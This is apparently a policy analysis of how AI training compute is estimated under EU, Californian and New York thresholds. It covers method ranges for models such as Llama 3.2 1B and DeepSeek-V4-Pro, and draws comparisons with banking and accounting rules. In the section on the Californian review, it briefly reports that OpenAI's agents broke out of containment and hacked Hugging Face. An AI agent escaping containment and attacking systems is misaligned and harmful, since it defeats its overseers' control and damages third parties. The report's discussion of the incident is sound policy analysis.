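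A court could instead count the original run toward the second company's total, since the definition of a frontier model includes that run. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether they fall within New York's law, which suggests it doesn't consider the question settled. Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, so they couldn't avoid a threshold by passing a checkpoint from one to the other. That wouldn't cover companies with no agreement between them.

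## How far apart are the lowest and highest defensible figures for published models?

When a developer publishes how it trained a model, the highest defensible figure for training compute is usually 1.2 to 1.5 times the lowest. If a key input is unpublished, the highest can be two to ten times the lowest. Most of that extra range exists because outsiders don't know the input. The developer does know it, so it can't use the extra range to choose a lower number.

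### What makes a figure defensible

A figure is defensible if the developer used a permitted method, can show the inputs, and states which definition of training compute it applied. Chip-hours alone are not enough. *Please Report Your Compute* asks researchers to publish the number of operations, ideally with the number format, and does not accept training time and hardware details as a substitute.

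Two figures for the same model can differ for three reasons:

- **Method:** one person counts from chip use and another from the model's design.
- **Unknown inputs:** someone has to guess a number, such as utilisation or the amount of training data.
- **Inclusion:** one figure covers work that the other leaves out, such as discarded rollouts.

Good records remove most of the unknown inputs and much of the difference between methods. Two developers with perfect logs can still report different totals if they make different choices about what to include.

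### How closely do the two methods agree?

The best evidence on method comes from the 23 models that Erben and colleagues took from Epoch AI's database. The two counts differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They were strongly correlated, with an R² of 0.897 (1 would be a perfect fit).

The R² is weak evidence that the two methods give similar counts. If one method always gave twice as much as the other, R² would be 1. R² can also be high in a sample that mixes small and very large models, even if the two counts for each model often differ by half.

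The standard deviation, 0.68, is more informative because it implies that at least one pair differs by more than a factor of two. If every ratio of the larger count to the smaller were between 1 and 2, with an average of 1.4, the standard deviation could be at most √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.49. This assumes that Erben and colleagues divided the larger count by the smaller, as they do in their worked formula.

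Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (2022) had found closer agreement. It applied both methods to "a few models", got results that differed by no more than a factor of 1.7, and concluded that the methods "tend to be within a factor of 2 of each other". Erben and colleagues cite this as a maximum difference of a factor of two, but the spread in their own larger sample suggests that a factor of two is typical rather than the maximum.

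Neither comparison shows how far apart the counts would be for a company with a reason to report a low figure. Such a sample can include only models whose developers have disclosed the design, training data and chip use, and developers of the largest closed models rarely do. The developers in the sample mostly published their numbers before any legal duty depended on those numbers.

The agreement may also be partly automatic, because developers often calculate utilisation from the model's design. The utilisation data are weak too, and Epoch AI left them out of its main analysis of growth in training compute partly for that reason.

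Comparing estimation methods doesn't measure disagreements about which compute to include. If both estimates for a model leave out the compute used to generate its synthetic data, they can agree and both be too low.

### What do missing inputs add?

Epoch AI labels each estimate in its database by how uncertain it is. The labels correspond to 90% confidence intervals.

| Label | Error in either direction | Top of the interval ÷ bottom | Typical case |
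|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | About 10 | The developer reports everything, or everything except utilisation |
| Likely | 10 times | 100 | The number format is also missing |
| Speculative | 31 times | About 1,000 | Training time and hardware come from secondhand reports |

MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on one Nvidia V100 chip, but its developers didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's faster matrix circuits. Epoch AI estimates that this missing information could change the compute figure by a factor of four.

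The range for GPT-4 is speculative. *Please Report Your Compute* gives an upper estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. An interval extending a factor of 30 in each direction from that figure would run from about 10^24 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP, which would include both the European threshold of 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26.

OpenAI knows how long it trained GPT-4 and on which chips, so it couldn't defend a figure from the bottom of that interval. A developer has to guess these inputs only before training, or when another company's model did part of the work.

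### The Commission's Model H

One of the European Commission's examples shows how a compute estimate can depend on an assumption about utilisation. Model H is an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The Commission used the chip's 16-bit peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s, assumed 50% utilisation and calculated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Slovak text of the guidelines, *Usmernenie k AI modelu na vseobecne ucely*, writes out the multiplication and corrects the result to 6.6 × 10^23.

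The Commission doesn't name its models, but Model H is probably Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that Meta released in September 2024. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.2 1B*, lists 370,000 hours of training on H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory, the same hours and chip that the Commission describes.

The model card also provides the inputs for an architecture-based count. The model has 1.23 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on up to 9 trillion tokens:

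6 × 1.23 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 = 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This count is a tenth of the Commission's figure and below its 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. The two counts would match only if utilisation were 5%, which is lower than anyone would ordinarily assume.

| Estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 6ND |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours at 50% utilisation | 6.6 × 10^23 | 9.9 |
| Chip-hours at 30%, Epoch AI's suggested value for large language models | 4.0 × 10^23 | 6.0 |
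| Chip-hours at 20%, the bottom of the usual range | 2.6 × 10^23 | 4.0 |
| 6ND | 6.6 × 10^22 | 1 |

Under Epoch AI's labels, an estimate from these chip-hours would count as "confident", because only utilisation is missing. But even at 30% utilisation, the estimate is six times the 6ND count, which is twice the error the label allows. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two counts as evidence of non-compliance, and the gap here is just under that threshold, at 9.9.

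#### What could explain the gap?

Attention is too small to explain the gap. If the model has 16 layers and a width of 2,048, which would be typical for its size, attention adds 22% to 6ND on texts of 8,192 tokens. Even if every text had filled the model's maximum input of about 131,000 tokens, the total would be only 4.5 times 6ND.

Repeated data is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The model would have had to process its 9 trillion tokens ten times, and there is no mention of repetition in the model card. The real number of tokens may also be lower, since the figure is given as "up to" 9 trillion, and a lower number would widen the gap.

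Meta trained the model partly to match the outputs of two larger Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Running both of these teacher models takes 156 billion operations per token, 21 times as many as training the student. The model card lists the time spent generating these outputs separately from the training hours, as a total of 86,000 hours for the whole Llama 3.2 text family.

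At 40% utilisation, those 86,000 hours still come to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, almost twice the student's own 6ND count, though the 1B model may have shared the teachers' outputs with the larger student. Even at their full 16-bit peak speed, the chips could have run both teachers over only about 2 trillion tokens in that time, far short of 9 trillion.

Post-training might account for some of the hours. The 9 trillion tokens cover only pre-training. Meta then ran several rounds of fine-tuning in which the model generated answers and software selected the best. Chips generate text slowly, so this could take many hours while adding few operations. It is unclear from the card how much of this work the 370,000 hours include.

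The 6ND figure could itself be too low, because Meta made the model by pruning a larger one and then used the teachers to restore its performance. If some of the 370,000 GPU-hours went into training the larger model, the tokens used in that training passed through more than the 1.23 billion parameters that 6ND counts. At 40% utilisation, 370,000 GPU-hours would be enough to train a model with about 10 billion parameters on all 9 trillion tokens.

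Llama 3.2 3B has 3.21 billion parameters, 2.6 times as many as Llama 3.2 1B, but its training took only 24% more GPU-hours (460,000). Its implied utilisation is 11%.

If each model's hours consist of a fixed part and a part proportional to its parameters, the fixed part is about 314,000 hours, and the remaining hours imply 33% utilisation, which is normal. This is weak evidence, because any two models fit such a line, but the plausible utilisation suggests that the chips spent most of their time on something that didn't depend on the student's size. That could have been loading the teachers' outputs from storage or training a larger model before pruning.

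If the chips were mostly waiting for data, the true figure is close to 6.6 × 10^22. If they were training a larger model, it could be several times higher. Only Meta could determine which happened, using its logs.

The uncertainty only slightly weakens the Commission's case for the 10^23 threshold. Using 6.6 × 10^22 as the estimate for Model H would move it from the highest of the eight examples to the lowest, but the median would fall only from about 1.6 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^23.

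### Ranges for six models

The table applies the same approach to models whose inputs appear in earlier sections. The last column shows whether the developer could choose a figure from the range or the range exists only because outsiders lack information.

| Model | Lowest (FLOP) | Highest (FLOP) | Highest ÷ lowest | What drives the range | Can the developer choose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 1.2 | Method: 6ND or chip-hours | Yes |
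| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 | Whether and how to count attention | Largely |
| phi-4 | 1.2 × its own training | 1.7 × its own training | 1.4 | Unknown size of GPT-4o, which wrote the synthetic data | Only if it can't find out |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.3 | Unpublished reinforcement learning | No |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 | Unpublished number of tokens | No |
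| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.6 × 10^22 | 6.6 × 10^23 | 9.9 | Assumed utilisation | No |

For Llama 3.1 405B, the higher figure uses all the chip-hours and Meta's measured utilisation of 41%. The higher and lower figures are both within 30% of the more detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so Meta could have reported either.

DeepSeek-V3's lower figure is 6ND, counting only active parameters. The higher figure uses the chip speed that DeepSeek published, which counts the unnecessary half of the attention computation. If DeepSeek also included the reinforcement learning used to train R1, V3's teacher model, at a fifth of the pre-training compute, the highest figure would be about 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.5 times the lowest.

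The range for phi-4 depends on a guess about the size of another company's model, GPT-4o, which generated synthetic data for it. Suppose that generating the data took a third as much compute as training phi-4, if GPT-4o has 100 billion active parameters. Assuming 50 billion would halve the generation compute and assuming 200 billion would double it, so the total would be between 1.17 and 1.67 times the compute used to train phi-4.

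DeepSeek hasn't published how much reinforcement learning V4-Pro received. The lower figure in the table excludes reinforcement learning and the input embeddings. The higher figure assumes reinforcement learning took a fifth as much compute as pre-training, and adds 4% for the extra prediction head and 2.5% for rounding in the published inputs. DeepSeek knows how much reinforcement learning it did and has to count it, so its own range is narrower.

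The range for Kimi K3 comes from assuming it was trained on as many tokens as either Kimi K2 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Moonshot AI knows the actual count, and using it would remove this source of spread.

The ranges are therefore widest for the models whose developers disclosed the least. Where developers disclosed the main inputs, the range is similar to the average gap of 1.4 in Erben and colleagues' sample. The table can't show how much a closed developer could change its figure by choosing which compute to count, because nobody outside the company knows how many rollouts it discarded or how much private data it generated.

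### How do the differences combine?

Multiplying the largest possible effects of every choice overstates the range, because many choices affect only part of a run, some can't occur together, and others break the rules.

This invented run combines examples from earlier sections. A developer pre-trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Attention adds 5% to the compute given by the short formula, and the chips repeat the whole forward pass to save memory. The developer then generates 8 trillion tokens of rollouts and trains on 2 trillion of them. A model of the same size had earlier generated 8 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, and the developer kept a quarter of them for pre-training.

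| Part of the run | Lowest count (FLOP) | Highest count (FLOP) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 × 10^24 (6ND) | 8.4 × 10^24 (with attention and repeated operations) | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10^24 (training step only) | 2.8 × 10^24 (with all rollouts) | 2.3 |
| Synthetic data | 0 (left out) | 1.6 × 10^24 (with all samples) | – |
| **Total** | **7.2 × 10^24** | **1.28 × 10^25** | **1.8** |

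The totals differ by a factor of only 1.8, although multiplying the first two ratios, even without synthetic data, gives 3.3. A run's total compute is the sum of its parts, so a large disagreement about a small part has a limited effect on the total.

Even a factor of 1.8 overstates the range, because the low counts for rollouts and synthetic data are hard to defend under the Commission's rules. If the developer counts both in full, the lowest total rises to 1.04 × 10^25 and the range narrows to a factor of 1.2. The remaining difference comes from attention and from the repeated operations, which the developer may include or leave out.

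Ignoring the rules can make a range look much wider. For DeepSeek-V3, using total parameters gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 27 times the 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP from mixing up the chip's two peak speeds, but neither is a permitted estimate.

Other combinations aren't defensible because they count something twice, such as adding a third for repeated operations to a count that already includes them through hardware FLOP utilisation. The choice of attention convention doesn't affect a count based on the chips' counters, which record the arithmetic the chips performed.

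A sounder way to find the range is to calculate complete totals:

1. Fix the definition of training compute that applies to the threshold.
2. Divide the run into parts, such as pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data.
3. List the permitted counts for each part, leaving out any that the developer knows to be wrong.
4. Add up every consistent combination, then divide the highest total by the lowest.

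#### Errors and choices

Honest errors combine differently from choices. Suppose a developer's figures for chip-hours and peak speed could each be wrong by 5%, and its utilisation by 10%. If all three were too high, the count would be 21% too high. But independent errors often partly cancel, so the typical combined error is smaller:

√(5² + 5² + 10²) = 12%

A developer that wants a low figure can leave out repeated operations, count only the necessary half of attention and subtract lost steps. Each choice lowers the total. A regulator that assumes these differences are random, and so tend to cancel out, will underestimate how much they can lower the reported figure.

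The European Commission's 30% margin applies to the "overall" error, so a developer's estimate for one part of training can be off by more than 30%. If reinforcement learning makes up a fifth of the reported total, a 40% error in the reinforcement learning figure changes the total by 8%.

The margin adds to the effect of the choice about repeated operations. In the invented run, the full count is 1.07 × 10^25 without them and 1.28 × 10^25 with them. A developer that leaves them out and honestly underestimates the rest could report as little as 8.2 × 10^24. One that includes them and honestly overestimates could report as much as 1.8 × 10^25, which is 2.2 times the lower figure. Neither could choose freely within that range, because each must report its best judgement.

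## When does the choice of method change a developer's obligations?

The choice of method changes a developer's obligations only if a threshold lies between the lowest and highest defensible figures for its model. If the highest figure is twice the lowest, the lowest must be between half the threshold and the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, falls under the same rules whichever figure Meta uses. The European threshold lies within the range for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

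### How many models are close to a threshold?

Most large developers keep their training compute secret, so the number has to be forecast. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how much compute the world would have for AI and assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026. They divided that compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

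| Models above | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

For comparison, they cite an Epoch AI count from April 2025 of about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26.

The medians imply about 15 new models between 10^25 and 10^26 in 2026, and another 15 between 10^26 and 10^27. A factor of two covers 30% of a tenfold band on a logarithmic scale (log 2 = 0.30). If models are spread evenly on that scale, as Kumar and Manning's method roughly implies, four or five new models a year fall in any twofold range within these bands.

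| Highest figure ÷ lowest | New models in 2026 that could fall on either side, per threshold | All models by the end of 2026, per threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 16 |

For the 10^25 threshold, these numbers are based on the assumption that models are as common just below it as just above it. Models are probably more common just below it, because smaller models are cheaper to train. Kumar and Manning also relied on a database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. But some of the models they count will never be sold in the EU.

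The forecast is uncertain. Erben and colleagues made their own for the 10^25 threshold, covering dates from August 2025 to August 2026, and their intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

More models are close to the 10^23 threshold, where the duties are lighter. The database that Kumar and Manning used had 35 models between 10^23 and 10^24 by the end of 2023, which would put about ten of them within a factor of two of 10^23.

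### Is the freedom harmless?

The choice of method arguably seldom changes a developer's obligations. The European and American thresholds are a factor of ten apart, while careful estimates for one model usually differ by much less than a factor of two. Even if a change of method doubles a developer's count from 2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25, the count is still above the European threshold and below the American one.

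Growth in training compute also limits the benefit of a low count. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, halving the count delays crossing a threshold by only six months, so a developer that stays below the threshold with one model will probably cross it with the next. Erben and colleagues add that the threshold doesn't have to be a perfect test, because the European Commission can designate a model below it. But the Commission must first learn that such a model is unusually capable, and California's law provides no equivalent power.

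Developers choose the size of their runs, which weakens this argument. An even spread of models is a fair assumption only if no developer is aiming for a particular figure. A developer that wants to avoid the European duties can lawfully plan a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP without needing a favourable estimation method. If its highest defensible estimate is 1.5 times its lowest, it can plan a larger run, with estimates ranging from 9.9 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the extra compute equals about three and a half months of growth.

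That is a modest gain in capability, but the developer also avoids every duty attached to the threshold. If many developers did this, models would cluster just below the threshold and the estimate of five a year would be too low. Nobody has shown that this is happening. The short formula puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro 3% below 10^25, but one model in that position could easily be a coincidence.

More efficient training is a bigger problem, because it can bring very capable models close to a threshold, or below it, without any planning.

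### Anthropic's models and the dispute over 10^25

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on 4 December 2026. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, and that some took considerably less. He added that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

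McCandlish didn't give a total for any model or explain how Anthropic counts. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a later clarification that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. It is still unclear whether the figure also includes, for example, private synthetic data, discarded rollouts and repeated operations. These details don't matter for a model at 3 × 10^25. But if Anthropic puts a model at 8 × 10^25, counting a full repeat of the forward pass would push it over the American threshold.

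It is also unclear which models are below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the same post, guesses that several versions of Claude Opus are, and that the larger Mythos and Fable models used more compute. Nesov had previously put the initial training of the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26. If the new guess is right, the old estimate was at least three times too high. Errors of that size are typical of outside estimates and make them far too imprecise to determine which side of a threshold a model is on.

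The statement also suggests that Kumar and Manning's forecast may place too many models above 10^26 and too few just below it. One company's models aren't enough to establish this, but Anthropic is among the developers whose models the forecast would place well above 10^26.

#### Should the American threshold be lower?

Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though it can't see their figures. McCandlish also argued that rules should consider what a model can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run.

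David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that the threshold is about a hundred times below the 10^27 FLOP of leading models, so it would cover developers of much weaker systems, and that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

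McCandlish's statement, four days later, weakens the first part of this objection. If some frontier models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, a threshold of 10^25 is within a factor of ten of them. The concern about small companies is stronger, but it depends on who has to comply. Anthropic's proposal covers only large developers, and a revenue condition like the $500 million minimum in existing state laws would exempt most small ones.

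Lowering the threshold would cover more models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will be above 10^25 at the end of 2026, compared with 24 above 10^26. In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU instead raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommended this partly because they thought the lower threshold would cover older models that probably posed no systemic risk. Their recommendation looks worse now that a leading developer has reported frontier models below 10^26.

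Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 wouldn't make the choice of method less important overall. If models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the change would affect which developers are near the threshold but not how many. A Claude model at 8 × 10^25 would be too far above it for any permitted method to bring it under, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and perhaps Kimi K3, would be close to the American threshold as well as the European one.

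Regulators could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that each year through 2028, 14 to 16 new models would be within a factor of ten of the largest run. The threshold would then depend on the estimate reported by the developer of the largest run, so that developer's choice of method could change other developers' obligations.

#### The Californian review

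Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the state found the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the incident outside the rules. But the incident is weak evidence about the compute threshold, because SB 53 also limits reportable incidents by the harm they cause, such as death or injury. The hack might have gone unreported even if the model was far above 10^26.

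California published a review of its AI safety rules on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the review recommends state baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. A standard that applied to every company wouldn't depend on a compute count. The legislature could still limit the more expensive duties to models above a compute threshold, and would then have to decide whether to prescribe a method for estimating compute.

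*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that which companies the policy should cover is one of the choices California still has to make in implementing SB 53.

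### Companies that modify someone else's model

Under the EU's one-third rule, a company that modifies another developer's model avoids a provider's duties if the modification used less than a third of the original model's compute. Both figures are estimates, so a low count for the modification or a high count for the original helps the company stay below the threshold. If it doesn't, the duties cover only its changes.

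Suppose a company trains Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on another 5 trillion tokens. The short formula gives 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP for this modification. Meta's model card supports two very different estimates of the original model's training compute.

| Count of the original model | Original (FLOP) | Modification as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND, with 9 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10^23 | 56% |
| 460,000 chip-hours at 50% utilisation | 8.2 × 10^23 | 12% |

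The company is a provider according to the first row but not the second. It could point out that the European Commission assumed 50% utilisation for what is probably the smaller model in the same family. But Meta's figures imply 11%, and a company that had noticed this could hardly call 50% its best judgement.

The first row is more reliable because it uses the same method for both numbers. The parameters cancel, leaving 5 trillion tokens divided by 9 trillion. Most errors in 6ND cancel too, as long as the company trains on texts of similar length and doesn't freeze part of the model.

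Small differences also matter more here than in a single count, because the share is a ratio of two estimates and their errors can compound. If each estimate can vary by a factor of 1.3, the ratio can vary by a factor of about 1.7. If the Commission's 30% margin applies to each estimate separately, two honest errors in opposite directions could make a true share of 62% look like a third.

A modifier can most easily control how much compute it counts for the modification when it uses reinforcement learning. If it keeps one rollout in four and counts only the training step, it lowers that count by 57%. The Commission's general rule probably doesn't allow this method for the 10^25 threshold, but a modifier could argue that the narrower definition applies if the original model has no systemic risk.

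The original developer often hasn't published enough for anyone to calculate the model's training compute. In that case, the Commission's guidelines replace the missing figure with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, or 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. The limit for the modification is a third of that threshold.

The modifier therefore has a reason to find an estimate, preferably a high one, instead of using the fallback. The high estimate for Kimi K3, for example, is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that adopted it could use 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model before becoming a provider, compared with 3.3 × 10^24 under the fallback. The guidelines allow the fallback only when the modifier can't know or estimate the original model's compute, but they don't specify how good an estimate has to be.

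For now, the rule affects few companies that build on the largest models. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modification that large would exceed the systemic-risk threshold by itself.

### When the estimate is due

A low estimate can also delay a notification that the developer eventually has to make. In the EU, the two-week notification period begins when a model passes 10^25 FLOP or when it becomes known that it will, whichever comes first.

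Erben and colleagues set out what a developer knows at each stage:

| Stage | Time before training | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the chips | 3–12 months | Approximate model size and the most compute available |
| Designing the model | 1–3 months | Architecture, approximate number of parameters, amount of data |
| Small test runs | 2–6 weeks | Tested design and settings |
| Committing the chips | Up to 2 weeks | Final configuration and expected utilisation |

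They recommend notification at the last of these stages. By then the developer can make both kinds of count and has a minimum and maximum planned duration for the run.

Suppose the developer of the longer invented run described earlier, which lasts 60 days, commits the chips ten days before training starts. If it relies on the hardware-based count of 1.04 × 10^25, it already knows that the model will pass the threshold and has to notify the Commission by day 4 of training, but it has nothing to notify if it relies on the architecture-based count of 9.0 × 10^24.

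Suppose the second developer decides on day 60 to add reinforcement learning that takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Its total will be 1.06 × 10^25, and its two-week deadline will fall on day 74, ten weeks after the first developer's. The delay is lawful only if the decision was new. Cumulative compute includes work that "will contribute" to the model's capabilities, so a developer that had planned the reinforcement learning from the beginning should have included it in its first estimate.

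When a developer notifies, it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Erben and colleagues note that this is hard to demonstrate before the model exists, when the developer can only compare the design with earlier models. After pre-training, the developer has test results to submit, so it may prefer to notify late.

They suggest that each developer notify the Commission when it decides how much compute to use, after training, and again when the model is final. The Commission could then compare the forecast with the result. This would reveal developers that habitually underestimate, but only those whose first estimate was high enough to require notification.

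The two-week rule is harder to apply when training has no clear beginning. Some developers keep updating a model they have already trained, and its compute accumulates over many months. Erben and colleagues propose that the duty to notify begin when the developer commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. Without such a rule, a developer could plan one small update at a time and notify only when the next one would pass the threshold.

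Timing matters less in California and New York, where a developer publishes its transparency report when it deploys a model. By then the developer has complete training logs and no longer needs to forecast its training compute.

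## How have other fields dealt with a free choice of method?

Regulators and standard setters in other fields have mostly let firms choose their method but limited what they can gain from the choice. Four cases show different limits.

| Reported number | Why the choice of method matters to the firm | Limit on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's required capital | Lower estimates of risk mean less capital | At least 72.5% of the result from a standard method |
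| A company's profit | Changing method can make a year look better | The same method every year, with earlier years restated after a change |
| Taxable profit on goods sold | When prices rise, one method gives a lower tax bill | The same method in reports to owners and lenders |
| Emissions from purchased electricity | Buying certificates lowers the figure | A second figure that ignores certificates |

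### Banks' own risk models

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under Basel I (1988), the first international agreement on bank capital, each loan had one of five fixed risk weights. If capital has to be 8% of weighted loans, a €100 million loan needs €8 million of capital at a weight of 100% and €4 million at 50%.

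Basel II, introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate the risk of each loan. The main estimate is the probability that the borrower will default within a year. A lower probability reduces the loan's risk weight, so the bank needs less capital.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the effect in Germany. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the models, but those banks made about half of the loans. They moved their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, because supervisors had to approve each model. They also reported default probabilities for loans they hadn't yet moved, although those estimates didn't affect capital at that stage.

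Sometimes two of these banks lent to the same firm in the same year, and only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. Both were estimating the same probability. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than the others, which reduced the requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%.

An unexpected default would affect both banks' loans, so bad luck doesn't explain this gap. An honest misjudgement is also unlikely, because banks charged higher interest on the loans whose estimates affected capital, so they apparently knew these loans were risky. Estimates were also lower at banks that were short of capital, and the problem was worse where banks could estimate more of the inputs themselves.

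The shortfall was larger when measured against actual defaults. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The calculation is rough and covers a period that included a recession, but they found the same pattern in every year up to 2012.

Behn and colleagues found that the banks' models performed worst on new loans. In 2010, estimated default rates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual rates by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Banks did not cut their estimate for an existing borrower when its loan moved to the new approach, and Behn and colleagues don't accuse them of fraud. They compare the pattern to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

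The banks' estimates were low even though supervisors had examined every model and banks had to show that they had already used it internally for three years. The understatement was smaller for the few borrowers with a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with the rating.

#### The output floor

The next agreement, Basel III, kept the models but added an output floor. A bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets with both its models and the standard method, and the total it uses can't be less than 72.5% of the standard result. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. If the models give €80 billion, it can use that.

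Countries are still phasing in the floor. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Transitional arrangements* start the floor at 50% in January 2023 and raise it to 55% a year later. The EU included the 72.5% floor in a regulation published in June 2024, according to *Basel III*, a summary by the trade association ISLA. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025) reports that the UK intends to introduce most of the package by January 2027 and the full floor by 2030. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* describes implementation across the EU, UK and US as fragmented.

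The floor will probably affect a minority of banks directly. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, an article on Risk.net, cites a Basel Committee forecast that the floor would determine the requirement for 24% of banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021. Other banks can still understate risk as long as their results stay above the floor. A bank whose accurate result would equal that of the standard method could report up to 27.5% less.

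The German evidence shows that estimates can drift downwards without fraud, even when officials approve the method, and the same could happen under compute rules. But a bank saves capital with every reduction in its estimated risk, whereas an AI developer gains from a lower compute estimate only if it puts the model below a threshold. Any similar bias in compute figures should therefore be concentrated near the thresholds.

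Compute is also easier to check than default risk. Nobody can observe the probability that one firm will default, so Behn and colleagues needed thousands of loans to find the bias. A training run has a definite number of operations, so anyone with its logs can detect a single bad estimate. However, only one developer has the records of a given run, whereas two banks can estimate the risk of the same borrower.

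The floor also depends on a standard calculation that a supervisor can repeat, which compute rules don't have.

### Changing an accounting method

Companies also have some freedom in how they measure profit, but they report every year, and investors compare one year with the next. The main international rule on consistency is the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements*, or IAS 8. The IASB is the International Accounting Standards Board. It distinguishes between two things that a company might change:

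- An **accounting policy** is a principle or convention for preparing the accounts, such as recording an investment property at its original cost or at its current value.
- An **accounting estimate** is an amount that the company can't observe directly, such as how much its customers will fail to pay.

A company has to use the same accounting policies from year to year. It can change one only if a standard requires the change, or if the new policy gives reliable and more relevant information. After a voluntary change, it restates the earlier years in its accounts as if it had always used the new policy. It also has to explain why the new policy is better and show how much each affected line has changed.

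Suppose a company bought a building for €10 million and has always recorded it at cost, ignoring depreciation. The building was worth €12 million at the end of last year and is worth €13 million now. The company now switches to current value. Last year's accounts are restated to show the building at €12 million, so this year's profit includes a gain of €1 million. Without restatement, this year's profit would include a gain of €3 million, of which €2 million came from earlier years.

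An earlier version of IAS 8 let companies include the whole adjustment in the current year's profit. The IASB removed that option, as it explains in a document reproduced by XRB, New Zealand's accounting standards body.

A change of estimate affects only current and future years. Suppose a company spreads the €10 million cost of a machine over ten years, then decides after four years that the machine will last 15 years in total. It spreads the remaining €6 million over the next 11 years, so the yearly cost falls from €1 million to about €545,000. The company must disclose the nature and amount of the change.

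Under IAS 8, only a change of accounting policy requires a good reason and restatement. Measuring something on a different basis is a change of policy, while using a new technique or input for the same measurement is a change of estimate. If a company finds it difficult to tell which it has made, it treats the change as one of estimate, so neither requirement applies.

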